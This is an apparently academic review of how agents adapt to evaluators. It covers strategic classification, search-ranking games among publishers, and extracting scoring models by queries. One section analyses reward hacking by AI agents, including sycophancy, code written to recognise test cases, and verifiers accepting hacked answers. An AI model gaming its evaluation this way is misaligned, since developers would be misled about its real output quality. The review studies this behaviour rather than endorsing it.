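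*Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) also objects that causal and non-causal hidden factors may both change the same visible feature, in which case calling the feature itself causal or non-causal is sometimes meaningless. Test marks are an example, and Kleinberg and Raghavan's approach handles them better because it tracks activities.

Relying on causal features can work very well in the right conditions. Suppose borrowers with incomes above 40 always repay and those below 30 never do, while between 30 and 40, repayment depends on something the bank can't see. The bank sets its cutoff at 40, and every applicant is willing to raise their income by at least 10 to get a loan. Applicants between 30 and 40 raise their income to 40 and then repay. Anyone below 30 either does the same or keeps their current income and is correctly rejected.

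Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, proved a general version of this, in which the rule makes no errors and continues to make none if applicants become even more determined. But if the uncertain range has no upper end, the guarantee no longer holds. The bank may then do worse by ignoring features that only correlate with repayment, because those features still carry information.

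Some work lets outcomes change without this guarantee. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) gives a learning algorithm that allows for changes in both features and outcomes. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) assumes, instead of sorting the features, that the old relation between features and outcomes still holds after people change their features. With a single feature, the most accurate cutoff then lies in the range from the ordinary cutoff to the higher one that fully offsets gaming. The assumption is reasonable for coursework, but for books in the attic it would mean that a child whose parents have just bought 50 books will do as well as one who grew up with them.

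### AI agents as multi-task workers

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multi-task model to AI. Reward hacking is their term for an AI agent getting high measured scores without doing what its developer wanted. They start from five axioms:

1. The quality of an output has $N$ dimensions, where $N$ is at least 2.
2. The evaluation covers only $K$ of them, and $K$ is less than $N$.
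3. The agent responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a limited budget of effort.
5. With $T$ tools, the number of dimensions is at least $T+\alpha T(T-1)/2$, where $\alpha$ is the share of tool pairs that interact.

The evaluator gives dimension $i$ a true weight $w_i$, and the evaluation gives it a reward weight $r_i$. Wang and Huang then assume that the agent acts as if its own weights were

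$$\tilde w_i=\begin{cases}\lambda r_i+(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the dimension is measured}\\(1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it is not}\end{cases}$$

The alignment gap $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how far the agent follows the evaluation instead of what the evaluator wants. Effort $e_i$ produces quality $g_i(e_i)$ in dimension $i$, with diminishing returns.

Wang and Huang prove in Proposition 1 that unmeasured dimensions never get more effort than they ideally would, and usually get less, so total true quality falls short. The proof uses the ratio of the agent's weight on each dimension to its true weight, which is lowest for the unmeasured dimensions. If an unmeasured dimension got more than its ideal effort, every other dimension would too, because the agent weights those at least as heavily relative to their true weights. Total effort would then exceed the budget, which is impossible.

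The proof is sound, but in addition to the axioms, it requires each unit of effort to improve only one dimension. The proposition also gives no minimum size for the loss, which could be tiny.

### The distortion index

Wang and Huang call the ratio $D_i=\tilde w_i/w_i$ the distortion index. Part (b) of their Corollary 1 is false. It states that if all dimensions turn effort into quality in the same way, any measured dimension whose reward weight exceeds its true weight gets too much effort. A counterexample has three dimensions with a true weight of 1 each, an alignment gap of 0.5, and a budget of 3. Quality is the square root of effort, so the ideal is 1 unit of effort for each dimension.

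| Dimension | Reward weight | Distortion index | Agent's effort | Ideal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Second | 5 | 3 | 2.58 | 1 |
| Third | Not measured | 0.5 | 0.07 | 1 |

The evaluation rewards the first dimension above its true weight, but it rewards the second so much more that the agent puts only about a third of the ideal effort into the first. True quality across all three dimensions is 2.46 instead of 3.

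To correct the condition, compare what a little more effort is worth under each plan. The ideal plan equalizes $w_i g_i'(e_i)$ across dimensions at some value $\mu^{\text{ideal}}$. The agent equalizes $\tilde w_i g_i'(e_i)$ at another value, $\mu^{\text{agent}}$. These two numbers are the budget multipliers, the value of one extra unit of budget under each plan. Dividing one equation by the other, and remembering that returns diminish, shows that a dimension gets too much effort exactly when

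$$D_i>\frac{\mu^{\text{agent}}}{\mu^{\text{ideal}}}$$

as long as both plans give it some effort. In the example the multipliers are about 0.93 and 0.50, so the index has to exceed 1.87. The first dimension's index is only 1.1.

Under part (c) of the corollary, a measured dimension gets too little if its reward weight is below its true weight. This fails for the same reason. If the evaluation measures only the first dimension and gives it a reward weight of 0.8, that dimension's index is 0.9. The agent still gives it 1.85 units, because the other two dimensions earn no reward.

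If the indices differ, the dimension with the highest index still gets too much effort and the one with the lowest still gets too little. Wang and Huang's explanation of sycophancy, in which a reward model overvalues pleasing answers relative to accurate ones, therefore holds if pleasing the user has the highest index. To tell whether a dimension in the middle gets too much or too little effort, a developer also needs the ratio of the multipliers, which depends on every other dimension and on how fast returns diminish.

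Wang and Huang propose that developers calculate the index before release, using the reward model's gradients and estimates of the true weights. The index could be a useful warning about the worst cases, but it can't classify every dimension as over- or under-supplied. Ranking dimensions by index also doesn't show which gets the most effort, unless their true weights are equal.

*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, cites Wang and Huang but uses a different formula for its "distortion index". The library's index compares how well a set of test questions covers each dimension. A high value means poor coverage, whereas a high value of Wang and Huang's index means generous reward. Results from the software therefore don't test Wang and Huang's prediction.

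### Does evaluation fall behind as tools multiply?

Wang and Huang's Proposition 2 concerns agents that use tools, such as web search or a code interpreter. Each pair of tools can interact, so the number of dimensions on which an agent can fail grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than that, the share of dimensions it covers falls towards zero. For example, if every pair interacts and the developer runs five checks per tool, 10 tools have at least 55 dimensions and get 50 checks, while 100 tools have at least 5,050 dimensions and get 500 checks.

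The counting is correct if one accepts the fifth axiom. Wang and Huang then cite Proposition 1 to conclude that the distortion keeps growing as coverage falls, but Proposition 1 compares the agent with the ideal and doesn't show how the loss changes with coverage. The table gives true quality as a percentage of the ideal, again with true weights of 1, an alignment gap of 0.5 and square-root returns.

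| Share of dimensions measured | Each measured dimension has reward weight 5 | A fixed total reward, shared among measured dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 81% | 89% |
| 10% | 71% | 55% |
| 1% | 90% | 20% |

In the first case, the loss grows and then shrinks again. Under the model's assumptions, the agent partly cares about the true weights, so when it has almost nothing to gain from the evaluation, it divides most of its effort according to them. In the second case, the reward becomes concentrated on fewer and fewer dimensions, and the loss keeps growing. The danger therefore comes from strong rewards on a small part of the job, and low coverage alone doesn't determine the size of the loss. Wang and Huang suggest an experiment that gives the same agent more tools and measures quality on dimensions that nobody evaluates, but they haven't run it.

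They also consider the objection that one reward model could judge an agent's whole performance. They reply that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, however complicated the reward model is. But the agent in their own model maximizes a single number, a weighted sum. If a score counted all $N$ dimensions in proportion to their true weights, the agent would divide its effort perfectly. A single grade is likewise enough to make Kleinberg and Raghavan's student study. The hard part, for reward models and benchmarks alike, is building a score that responds to every dimension in the right proportion.

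### When the same effort serves measured and unmeasured quality

Wang and Huang accept that the distortion they describe is weaker when effort on a measured dimension also improves an unmeasured one, but they maintain that some under-investment persists unless the two go together perfectly. That conclusion doesn't follow when agents choose between activities that each affect several dimensions.

Suppose a developer values two qualities equally in a coding agent's programs, how many tests they pass and how easy they are to maintain, but measures only the tests passed. Each unit of effort the agent spends on careful programming adds 2 to both qualities. A unit spent writing code that merely recognizes the test cases adds 1 to test performance and nothing to maintainability. An agent that cares only about passing tests will therefore program carefully, which is also what the developer wants,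 even though maintainability is unmeasured and the shortcut would raise test performance without improving it.

If the shortcut adds 3 instead of 1, the agent takes it, and the developer gets 3 units of quality rather than the 4 that careful work would have given. If writing documentation adds 5 to ease of maintenance and nothing to the tests, the agent ignores it whether the shortcut adds 1 or 3, although documentation would add the most quality.

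An incomplete evaluation therefore doesn't make reward hacking inevitable. Reward hacking depends on whether a shortcut raises the score faster than good work does, or whether some valuable work doesn't raise the score at all. An agent that divides its effort among many activities with diminishing returns will rarely match the ideal division exactly, but the mismatch may be small, and that is a much weaker conclusion than the one Wang and Huang draw.

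An earlier result, from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), sounds even more pessimistic. The paper models a robot whose instructions leave out some of the things a person values, and proves that if the robot settles on a final state, everything left out ends up at its lowest possible level. In the model, giving up a little of any one thing always frees resources for any other, so the robot can always gain by sacrificing whatever its instructions omit. This assumption fits competition for a fixed amount of space or money, but not the careful programmer, for whom sacrificing ease of maintenance would also mean passing fewer tests.

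*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that a score can reward either real work or gaming, using a simulation of reinforcement learning with an imperfect verifier, a program that accepts or rejects a model's answers. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong, or "hacked". The share of all answers that are accepted and correct is then $p(1-q)$. If acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the hacked share rises from 10% to 20%, accepted, correct answers increase from 45% to 48% of the total. If the hacked share rises to 30% instead, they fall to 42%.

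The simulations started with the same acceptance rate and hacked share but differed in the features of the answers that the verifier rejected. In one setting, correctness rose briefly and then declined as the model earned more reward. In another, correctness and reward rose together throughout the plotted range.

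## What happens when publishers compete for rank under a known ranking function?

Only one page can come first in a web search, so a publisher's best response depends on what its rivals have written. The search engine's choice of ranking function also affects which pages it will have to rank later.

### The publishers' game

*A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2017) models this competition as a game in which publishers' strategies are the documents they write. In the basic version, each publisher writes one document about one topic. Publishers know the ranking function, which stays fixed, and the share $D(t)$ of searches about each topic $t$. A publisher's payoff is 1 when its document ranks first for a search on its topic and 0 otherwise. Ben Basat and colleagues also assume that users gain whatever publishers gain, so the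 publishers' total payoff measures how well the engine serves its users.

Most search methods build on the probability ranking principle, which Stephen Robertson set out in 1977. It says to rank documents by their estimated probability of being relevant to the query. No other ranking serves users better if the documents never change, all users want the same thing and one document's relevance doesn't depend on another's. But publishers change their documents. For example, a page might have a few sections of unique information and a few on popular subjects. If it ranks low for the popular subjects, its publisher may delete the unique sections to make the page look more focused, and users who wanted that information can no longer find it.

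Suppose two travel websites compete, and 70 of every 100 searches are about visas and 30 about vaccinations. If both sites write about visas, the engine picks one at random for each visa search, so they get 35 searches each on average. A site that switched to vaccinations would get only 30, so both stay with visas and neither answers the vaccination searches.

The price of anarchy measures this loss as the best possible total payoff divided by the total in the worst equilibrium, here 100/70, or about 1.43. Ben Basat and colleagues proved that with two equally good publishers it never exceeds 1.5 under the probability ranking principle, and that no ranking function can guarantee anything lower. In the example, the engine has to treat two visa pages alike, so each site can count on 35, while a vaccination page can't earn more than 30 even if it ranks first for every vaccination search.

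### Why random ranking can serve users better

The principle stops being the best choice when a page can cover both topics. Suppose a page on visas and vaccinations is worth 0.9 to a user, who has to find the relevant half, and a page on only the searched topic is worth 1. The principle therefore ranks the single-topic page higher. The table gives the two sites' payoffs per 100 searches, with the first site's payoff first.

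| First site writes about | Second site: visas | Second site: vaccinations | Second site: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visas | 35, 35 | 70, 30 | 70, 27 |
| Vaccinations | 30, 70 | 15, 15 | 30, 63 |
| Both | 27, 70 | 63, 30 | 45, 45 |

Whatever the other site does, writing only about visas pays best, so the total is still 70.

Ben Basat and colleagues propose a ranking function that sometimes puts the combined page above the visa page for a visa search. With these numbers it does so 32% of the time. When one site writes about visas and the other about both, each now earns 47.4. The site with the combined page would get only 35 by switching to visas, and the site with the visa page would get only 45 by switching to a combined page. Neither moves, and the total is about 95. (The sites could also end up choosing at random between the two kinds of page, which gives about 91.)

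If the web already had one visa page and one combined page, the principle would do slightly better, with a total of 97. But that pair wouldn't last under the principle, because the site with the combined page earns 27 and could earn 35 by switching to its rival's topic. By departing from the principle, the engine gives up a little relevance now but gets a web that covers more subjects.

This works for two topics if a combined page gives users more than half the value of a dedicated one and if the popular topic's share of searches is at least two thirds but not too close to 1. If a combined page gives users a third or less of the value of a dedicated one, no ranking function can improve on the guarantee of 1.5.

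Randomness can also help when publishers differ in quality. Suppose again that each page covers a single topic. The first site's visa page is worth 100 to users and its vaccination page 95. The second site's visa page is worth 90, and its vaccination page almost nothing. If the best page always comes first, the first site writes about visas and the second earns almost nothing. The total value is about 100, but it would be 185 if the first site wrote about vaccinations and the second about visas. Ben Basat and colleagues proved that the price of anarchy can come arbitrarily close to 2 in such cases, but never exceeds 2 if all the qualities differ.

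An alternative is to toss a coin between the two pages whenever the weaker one is at least about 68% as good as the stronger. The first site would then earn only 50 from visas, so it writes about vaccinations instead, and the total rises to 185. With two publishers, this rule lowers the guarantee from 2 to 1.683.

### Does the competition ever settle?

The price of anarchy describes equilibria, so it matters less if publishers never reach one. In 2019, Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz proved that better-response dynamics, in which publishers take turns making any change that benefits them, converge under the probability ranking principle. But in *The Search for Stability* (2023), Madmon, Pipano and colleagues found that publishers competing under the same principle often fail to reach an equilibrium.

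The 2019 result is about publishers who choose from a finite set of topics. For equally good publishers who write on one topic each, convergence is easy to prove. If $k_t$ publishers write about topic $t$, each earns $D(t)/k_t$. Now define

$$\Phi=\sum_t D(t)\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{k_t}\right)$$

When a publisher changes topic, $\Phi$ changes by exactly as much as that publisher's payoff. Every profitable change therefore raises $\Phi$, and since publishers can be assigned to topics in only finitely many ways, the profitable changes must eventually run out. A game with such a function is called a potential game, and $\Phi$ is its potential.

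Publishers of unequal quality also settle, provided that no two are equally good on a topic. The values of the winning documents can be listed from highest to lowest. A publisher who makes a profitable move wins its new topic with a document worth more than both the one it displaced and the publisher's previous earnings. Each move therefore raises the list in lexicographic order, where the first entry that differs decides which list is higher, so the list can never return to an earlier state.

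Madmon and colleagues change two things. A document is a point in a continuous space, like the numerical representations that neural search systems use, and publishers compete to be closest to a target that represents what users want. Each publisher also has an original document that it would prefer to keep. Its payoff is

$$u_i=r_i-\lambda\, d(x_i,x_i^0)$$

where $r_i$ is its chance of coming first, $d(x_i,x_i^0)$ is the distance between its current and original documents, and $\lambda$ sets how much that distance costs.

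Suppose the target is at 1, both original documents are at 0, and each publisher's payoff is its share of searches won minus 0.8 times the squared distance between its document and the original. If neither publisher moves, each gets 0.5. If one moves to 0.1, it wins every search and gets 1 − 0.008 = 0.992. The other then moves to 0.2, and they continue to overtake each other until one reaches the target, where its payoff is still 0.2. Its rival could only tie, for 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so it returns to its original document. With no close rival left, the winner moves back too, and the race starts again. This game has no pure Nash equilibrium.

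This result requires both changes. If rewriting carried no penalty, all the publishers could sit on the target and none would gain by leaving. If rewriting carried a penalty but equally good publishers chose among topics, subtracting their penalties from $\Phi$ would give a new potential, and the game would still settle. With both changes, the game doesn't settle because a publisher can always overtake a rival by a tiny amount, but the penalty for staying where the race ends is greater than the benefit of the rank.

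The cost also has to be high enough. Two publishers can both stay at the target if getting there costs each of them no more than 0.5, the value of ranking first in half the searches. If the cost in the example were 0.4 times the squared distance, each would earn 0.1 at the target, and either one would lose every search by moving away from it.

Madmon and colleagues simulated games with two publishers and a target placed at random in a square, with values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, and most runs under the principle never settled. Nearly all of these games do have an equilibrium, because random points in a square are rarely far enough apart for the cost to exceed 0.5. The simulated publishers fail to reach it because they move in steps of fixed sizes and almost never land exactly on the target. Real publishers can't match an ideal document exactly either, so the cycling may still be realistic,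 but it comes partly from the fixed step sizes and not only from the ranking function.

### Softer ranking functions

Under the principle, a tiny improvement can take a publisher from no top places to all of them. Madmon and colleagues propose two ranking functions that respond gradually. The softmax function gives each publisher a chance of coming first of

$$r_i=\frac{e^{-\beta d_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\beta d_j}}$$

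where $d_i$ is the distance of its document from the target. A higher $\beta$ makes the function more like the principle. Madmon and colleagues constructed a case in which two publishers can keep making profitable changes forever under softmax, so there is no guarantee of convergence. In their main simulations, however, every softmax run settled.

The linear function does come with a guarantee. With $n$ publishers, it sets

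$$r_i=\frac1n+a\,(\bar d_{-i}-d_i)$$

where $\bar d_{-i}$ is the average distance of the other publishers' documents from the target, and $a$ can be at most $1/n$. The rivals' documents add to or subtract from a publisher's chance but don't affect how much it gains by moving closer. It can therefore choose its best document without knowing what the others will do. Madmon and colleagues proved that this always gives a potential game. With squared distances and the largest allowed $a$, each publisher ends up at

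$$x_i=\frac{x^*+\lambda n\,x_i^0}{1+\lambda n}$$

where $x^*$ is the target. In the example with a cost of 0.8, both publishers stop at about 0.38. Relevance, which is 1 minus the squared distance from the target, rises from 0 to 0.62, while each publisher's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.38 because of the cost of rewriting.

When an engine rewards relevance more strongly, documents move closer to what users want, but publishers spend more on rewriting and still share the same number of top places. Madmon and colleagues found this trade-off in both families of functions, and the engine can adjust it through $\beta$ or $a$. Under the linear function, publishers' total payoff is lowest when the rewriting cost $\lambda$ equals $1/n$. Above that, a higher cost helps them because they rewrite so much less.

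In the simulations, softmax with $\beta$ at 5 or 10 gave users better results than the principle did. The principle is at least as good for any given pair of documents, but under it the publishers kept moving back towards their original documents, and users got worse results until the publishers began competing again.

The linear function has a serious drawback when there are many publishers. Because $a$ can't exceed $1/n$, no document can come first more than $2/n$ of the time. With ten publishers, the best page comes first at most 20% of the time, even if the other nine are useless. Madmon and colleagues suggest the function for niche subjects with few competitors, but even there a search engine would have to show many users a page it has scored lower.

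### One page competing for several queries

A publisher usually wants the same page to rank well for more than one query. *Competitive Retrieval* (Nachimovsky, Raiber and colleagues, 2024) models a page as a fixed amount of emphasis that its publisher divides among $m$ queries. The publisher's payoff is the number of queries on which the page ranks first. A page's score for a query rises with its emphasis on that query up to a peak $p$, then falls, as it might if the engine penalises pages that repeat search terms too often.

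Suppose first that there are two publishers and three queries, and that more emphasis always helps. A page that divides its emphasis equally loses two queries to a page that puts half on each of the first two. That page in turn loses two queries to one with a split of 0.6, 0 and 0.4. A rival can beat any division in this way, so there is no pure Nash equilibrium.

A low peak removes this problem because a page can reach the highest useful score for several queries at once. When there are fewer publishers than queries, Nachimovsky, Raiber and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists exactly when

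$$p\le\frac{1}{\lceil 2m/n-1\rceil}$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Two publishers competing for five queries need a peak of no more than a quarter of the page. If there are at least as many publishers as queries, an equilibrium always exists, since each can specialise.

Publishers may still fail to reach an equilibrium when one exists. With two publishers, three queries and a peak of 0.5, the condition for an equilibrium holds. Suppose the first publisher's page has emphasis (0.3, 0.4, 0) on the three queries and the second's has (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The second publisher changes to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) and wins all three queries. The first replies with (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and wins two, and the second then changes to (0, 0.4, 0.3) and wins two. Each publisher has made the best available change at every step, but they have now swapped their starting documents, apart from the order of the queries.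 The same sequence can therefore repeat forever.

Nachimovsky, Raiber and colleagues also ran contests in which 84 students wrote and revised short documents over ten rounds, without being told how the ranking worked. Each document competed for three differently worded queries on the same topic. Some contests used LambdaMART, a method that combines nine features of the document and query, and others used BERT, a neural language model. The researchers ran each kind of contest with and without AI writing tools.

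Among the documents that won at least one query, about two thirds won all three under LambdaMART, but only 7% to 9% did under BERT. On the queries they lost, these documents also ranked lower under BERT, averaging 3.2 to 3.5 out of five, compared with 2.1 to 2.4 under LambdaMART. Allowing AI tools made little difference to these figures.

One likely reason is that four of LambdaMART's nine features, such as length and variety of words, describe the document alone, so they are the same for every query. BERT's score was another of the nine, so the two methods in the contests weren't entirely separate. Still, competing under BERT looks much more like the game with several queries, because a change that helps with one wording may not help with another. The contests don't show whether an equilibrium exists under either method, since neither has the single peak that the proof assumes.

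*On the Power of Strategic Corpus Enrichment in Content Creation Games* (Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz, 2025) points out that the model is a version of the Colonel Blotto game, in which commanders divide their troops among battlefields. It proposes keeping the ordinary ranking function but adding a few fixed dummy documents to the collection. Publishers then have to match the dummies as well as beat each other.

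Suppose two publishers compete for four queries, with no limit on useful emphasis. Each could put half its page on two queries and leave the other two to its rival. Without dummies, this arrangement is unstable because a publisher can keep its own two queries with almost no emphasis and use the rest to take a third. Dummies that put slightly more than a quarter of a page on each query prevent this. Taking a third query still requires more than half a page, but holding the other two now requires more than a quarter each, so the total exceeds a page. Neither publisher can improve its position, even though the dummies never rank first.

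Nachimovsky and Tennenholtz proved that an engine never needs more dummy pages than there are publishers, however many queries there are. In the version where the dummies set the same minimum for every query, any sequence of best responses also leads to an equilibrium. An engine could get the same effect by publishing a minimum score for the top place, which seems more practical than filling its index with pages not meant for readers.

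### Rewarding variety

All of these ranking functions score each page for its relevance, so publishers competing for the same query still have reason to write similar pages. Search engines can instead diversify their results by marking down pages that resemble those already ranked above them. One common method, maximal marginal relevance, fills the ranking from the top and gives each remaining document $d$ the score

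$$(1-w)\,\text{relevance}(d)-w\max_{d'}\,\text{similarity}(d,d')$$

where $d'$ ranges over the documents already placed and $w$ is the weight on variety.

*Search results diversification in competitive search* (Mordo, Reinman et al., 2025) compared ranking by relevance alone with ranking that also rewards variety. Forty students competed in groups of four over seven rounds without knowing the ranking function. Publishers in that situation tend to copy earlier winners, but the students did so less when the ranking rewarded variety. The relevance of the rankings didn't differ significantly between the two methods.

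The penalty for similarity also changed how far documents fell when they lost first place. When ranking used relevance alone, 26% of first-place documents fell to second in the next round and 3% fell to third. With diversified ranking, 11% fell to second and 23% to third. Mordo and colleagues suggest that when a close copy overtakes the original, the original is then penalized as the duplicate.

*Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) analyses publishers who know the ranking function, which diversifies results. In its model, ranks below the first also benefit publishers, and each query has several aspects, such as the price and color of a phone. Of the two diversification methods it studies, xQuAD scores a document higher for covering aspects that the documents above it cover poorly, while xMMR scores it higher for being different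 from those documents.

xQuAD can lead every publisher to write the same document. Suppose that half of users care about an aspect at 0 and half about one at 1, and that a document's value to a user is 1 minus its squared distance from the relevant aspect. A document at 0.5 is worth 0.75 to everyone. If the second publisher copies it, the copy adds 0.75 of the remaining 0.25 for every user, or about 0.19, whereas a document at 0 would add the full 0.25 for only half the users, or 0.125 on average. Two specialised documents at 0 and 1 would serve users better, with a total value of 1 instead of 0.94, but the publishers have no reason to write them.

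Reinman and colleagues proved that this happens whenever the aspects are spread symmetrically around their average. They proposed utility-induced ranking, which fills each position with the document that adds the most expected value for users, given the documents above it. Value can mean coverage or novelty.

| Ranking method | Aspects | Publishers | Equilibrium guaranteed? | Do documents differ in equilibrium? |
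|---|---|---|---|---|
| xQuAD | Symmetric | Any number | Yes | No |
| xQuAD | Asymmetric | 3 or more | No | Not established |
| xMMR | Any | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| xMMR | Any | 3 or more | No | Yes, if one exists |
| Utility-induced, coverage | Symmetric | Any number | Yes | No |
| Utility-induced, coverage | Two, asymmetric | Any number | Yes | Yes |
| Utility-induced, novelty | Any | Any number | Yes | Yes |

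In simulations, 2 to 10 publishers took turns improving their documents, and they always reached a point where none of them made further changes under both kinds of utility-induced ranking. The novelty version is the only ranking in the table that guarantees both stability and variety for any number of publishers and any set of aspects.

The proof assumes that the engine breaks ties in a fixed order, for example by how many other sites link to each publisher. The first publisher in this order writes the best document for the top place, the second writes the best one given that choice, and so on. In the resulting equilibrium, the ranking follows the tie-breaking order, and no publisher can rise above those ahead of it by rewriting its document.

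## How do agents adapt to a scorer they cannot see?

Search engines keep their ranking functions secret, but anyone can see the rankings. A publisher whose page ranks fourth can read the page that ranks first and make its own more like it. Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017), in *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory*, studied whether this is a sensible response and whether people do it.

### The case for copying the winner

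In their model, each publisher's possible documents lie on a line. The position might be the number of times a document uses the search terms. Publishers don't know the ranking function, but they take it to be single-peaked, which means that, as in the earlier game with several queries, the score rises up to some best position and falls after it. (Formally, no document scores lower than both some document to its left and some document to its right.)

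The publishers compete for several rounds, and only first place earns a reward. Changing a document carries a tiny penalty that grows with the size of the change. After each round, everyone sees all the documents and their order.

Nash equilibrium is hard to apply here, because a publisher can't work out its best response without knowing the ranking function. It could assign a probability to each possible function, which would make this a Bayesian game. Reinman and colleagues leave that case out of their analysis. Raifer and colleagues use regret instead, which needs no probabilities. If the ranking function turns out to be $r$, publisher $i$'s regret is

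$$\max_{x}\,U_i(x,s_{-i};r)-U_i(s_i,s_{-i};r)$$

where $U_i$ is its total payoff, $s_i$ its own strategy and $s_{-i}$ the strategies of its rivals. The first term is the most it could have earned if it had known $r$. In a minimax regret equilibrium, each publisher's strategy makes its largest regret, over all the ranking functions it considers possible, as small as it can be given what the others do.

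Raifer and colleagues try to prove that such an equilibrium always exists by constructing one. Suppose one publisher's document uses the search terms twice, its rival's uses them six times, and the rival wins. The peak can't be at two or below, because the score would then fall from two to six and the first publisher would have won. Each round's result rules out some positions. In the proposed equilibrium, every publisher moves to the nearest document it could write that might still be at the peak. They argue that in the last round, only documents that might be at the peak have a chance of winning, so the publisher should pick the one that takes the least rewriting. They then apply the same reasoning to each earlier round, back to the first.

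The last winner's publisher leaves the document unchanged because it might already be at the peak. Publishers who lost imitate the winner by moving their documents closer to it, since the result has shown that the peak isn't on the side of their own documents facing away from the winner's.

The proof has a gap, though, because its strategies aren't always an equilibrium. Suppose the first publisher can use the search terms two, three, four or five times, and its rival can only write the document that uses them six times. Under the proof's strategy, the first publisher tries three, but five is safer. With a single peak, the score can't dip between three and six, so if three beats six, five does too. But if the peak is at five, three may lose where five would win. The publisher's largest regret is therefore nearly a whole win if it tries three, and only the small penalty for editing if it tries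 five. This example still has an equilibrium, and it strengthens the case for copying, because the losing publisher should go straight to the document most like the winner's.

Raifer and colleagues caution that the most effective ranking functions aren't single-peaked, and neither was the one in their experiments. The theorem is therefore about publishers who believe there is one peak and act on that belief. It doesn't show that copying the winner works against a real search engine.

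### What students did

Raifer and colleagues ran eight-round ranking competitions among 52 students for 31 queries, such as "used car parts" and "cheap internet". Each student competed for three queries, nearly always in groups of five, and could earn extra course credit by ranking highly. The ranker, LambdaMART, combined 25 features of the document and query, and the students knew neither the method nor the features. They could borrow parts of each other's documents, but a full copy automatically ranked last.

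The researchers traced documents that lost at least four rounds in a row before winning. These documents gradually moved towards the winners' values on measures such as the share of query words they contained and the variety of their vocabulary, whether they had started above or below those values. Winning students tended not to change their documents, but most students couldn't hold first place for more than three rounds in a row.

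The next winner was fairly predictable. For rounds in which first place changed hands, the researchers trained classifiers to pick the new winner from among the previous losers. The classifiers used no information about the ranker, only 15 measures of how each document had changed and how similar it was to the last winner. The best one labelled 87.8% of documents correctly as winners or losers, but predicting that every document loses already gets 75.3%. Picking the winner is a more useful test, and the classifier did so correctly about 75% of the time, against 24% for a random choice.

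The share of documents that human judges found relevant fell over the eight rounds. Raifer and colleagues attribute this to the students' efforts to rank highly, but the researchers' own rules also contributed. From the second round, the ranker marked down documents that resembled a relevant example the students had received at the start, and some students responded by adding irrelevant material.

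*Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020) looked for imitation on the real web, using archived pages from 2008 and 2009. Pages that reached the top after at least three months of losing had become more like the previous month's winner. This is weak evidence of copying, because the researchers ranked the pages themselves with a simple text-matching method and had no direct evidence that the pages' authors wanted to rank for those queries. Such a method gives similar pages similar scores, so a new winner will tend to resemble the old one even if nobody copied anything. The same effect could explain some of the drift among the students, since that analysis covered only losers who went on to win.

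More direct evidence comes from the competitions with 84 students described earlier. Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking-Incentivized Document Manipulations for Multiple Queries*, collected 44 of the prompts the students gave to AI writing tools. In 24 of them, the student had pasted in at least one winning document from the previous round. Losing documents converged on the winners under the neural ranker BERT as well as under LambdaMART.

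### Watching and querying

A publisher can learn from its rivals' pages because each one is a trial it didn't have to run itself. But it can't choose what its rivals try, so learning by watching them is slow.

Suppose a scorer accepts every submission above a pass mark somewhere between 0 and 1. An agent that sees $m$ random submissions and their results knows that the mark lies between the highest rejected one and the lowest accepted one, and this gap shrinks in proportion to $1/m$. An agent that can choose its own submissions can halve the gap with each query. It starts at 0.5 and, if the scorer rejects that, tries 0.75 next. After $q$ queries the gap is $1/2^q$, so ten queries narrow it to 1/1024, about as much as a thousand random submissions would. *Activized Learning* (2011) uses this kind of search to match $m$ random cases with only $\log_2 m+1$ queries.

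The advantage is less certain if the scorer is inconsistent. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) describes an earlier method that still needs only about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ queries to reduce the error to $\varepsilon$, but its guarantee requires $\varepsilon$ to be more than 16 times the error rate of the best possible pass mark. If the best mark gets 1% of cases wrong, the guarantee covers only errors above 16%. The advantage also depends on how often the agent can query the scorer. A developer can test ten outputs in seconds, while a college applicant may get one answer a year.

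A scorer that returns numbers gives away much more per query. Suppose it is linear, with $d$ features:

$$\text{score}(x)=b+w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d$$

The agent first sets every feature to 0 and gets $b$. It then sets only the first feature to 1 and gets $b+w_1$, then does the same for each remaining feature. After $d+1$ queries, or 13 for 12 features, it knows the whole formula. Other sets of $d+1$ queries also work, as long as no answer can be computed from the others.

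The same trick works for logistic regression, which converts such a sum into a probability, because the agent can convert the probability back into the sum. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used it against Amazon's prediction service. They recovered an equivalent copy of one model, which they had trained themselves as a stand-in for somebody else's, with 650 queries in 70 seconds. When they could see only the predicted category, their attacks on some kinds of model needed up to 100 times as many queries.

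### Why a neural scorer is different

No similar guarantee covers neural networks. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network follows a linear formula within each of many small regions, but the formula changes from region to region. With $d+1$ queries inside one region, an agent can recover that region's formula, but the formula may be wrong just outside the region.

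Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender proved in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (2022) that any method that can recover every ReLU network of a given size, with a small error at every input, needs exponentially more queries as the number of input variables and layers grows. In their example, a network with 15 input variables and seven layers would take more queries than there are atoms in the universe. The exponential growth remains even if the method chooses each query based on all the earlier answers.

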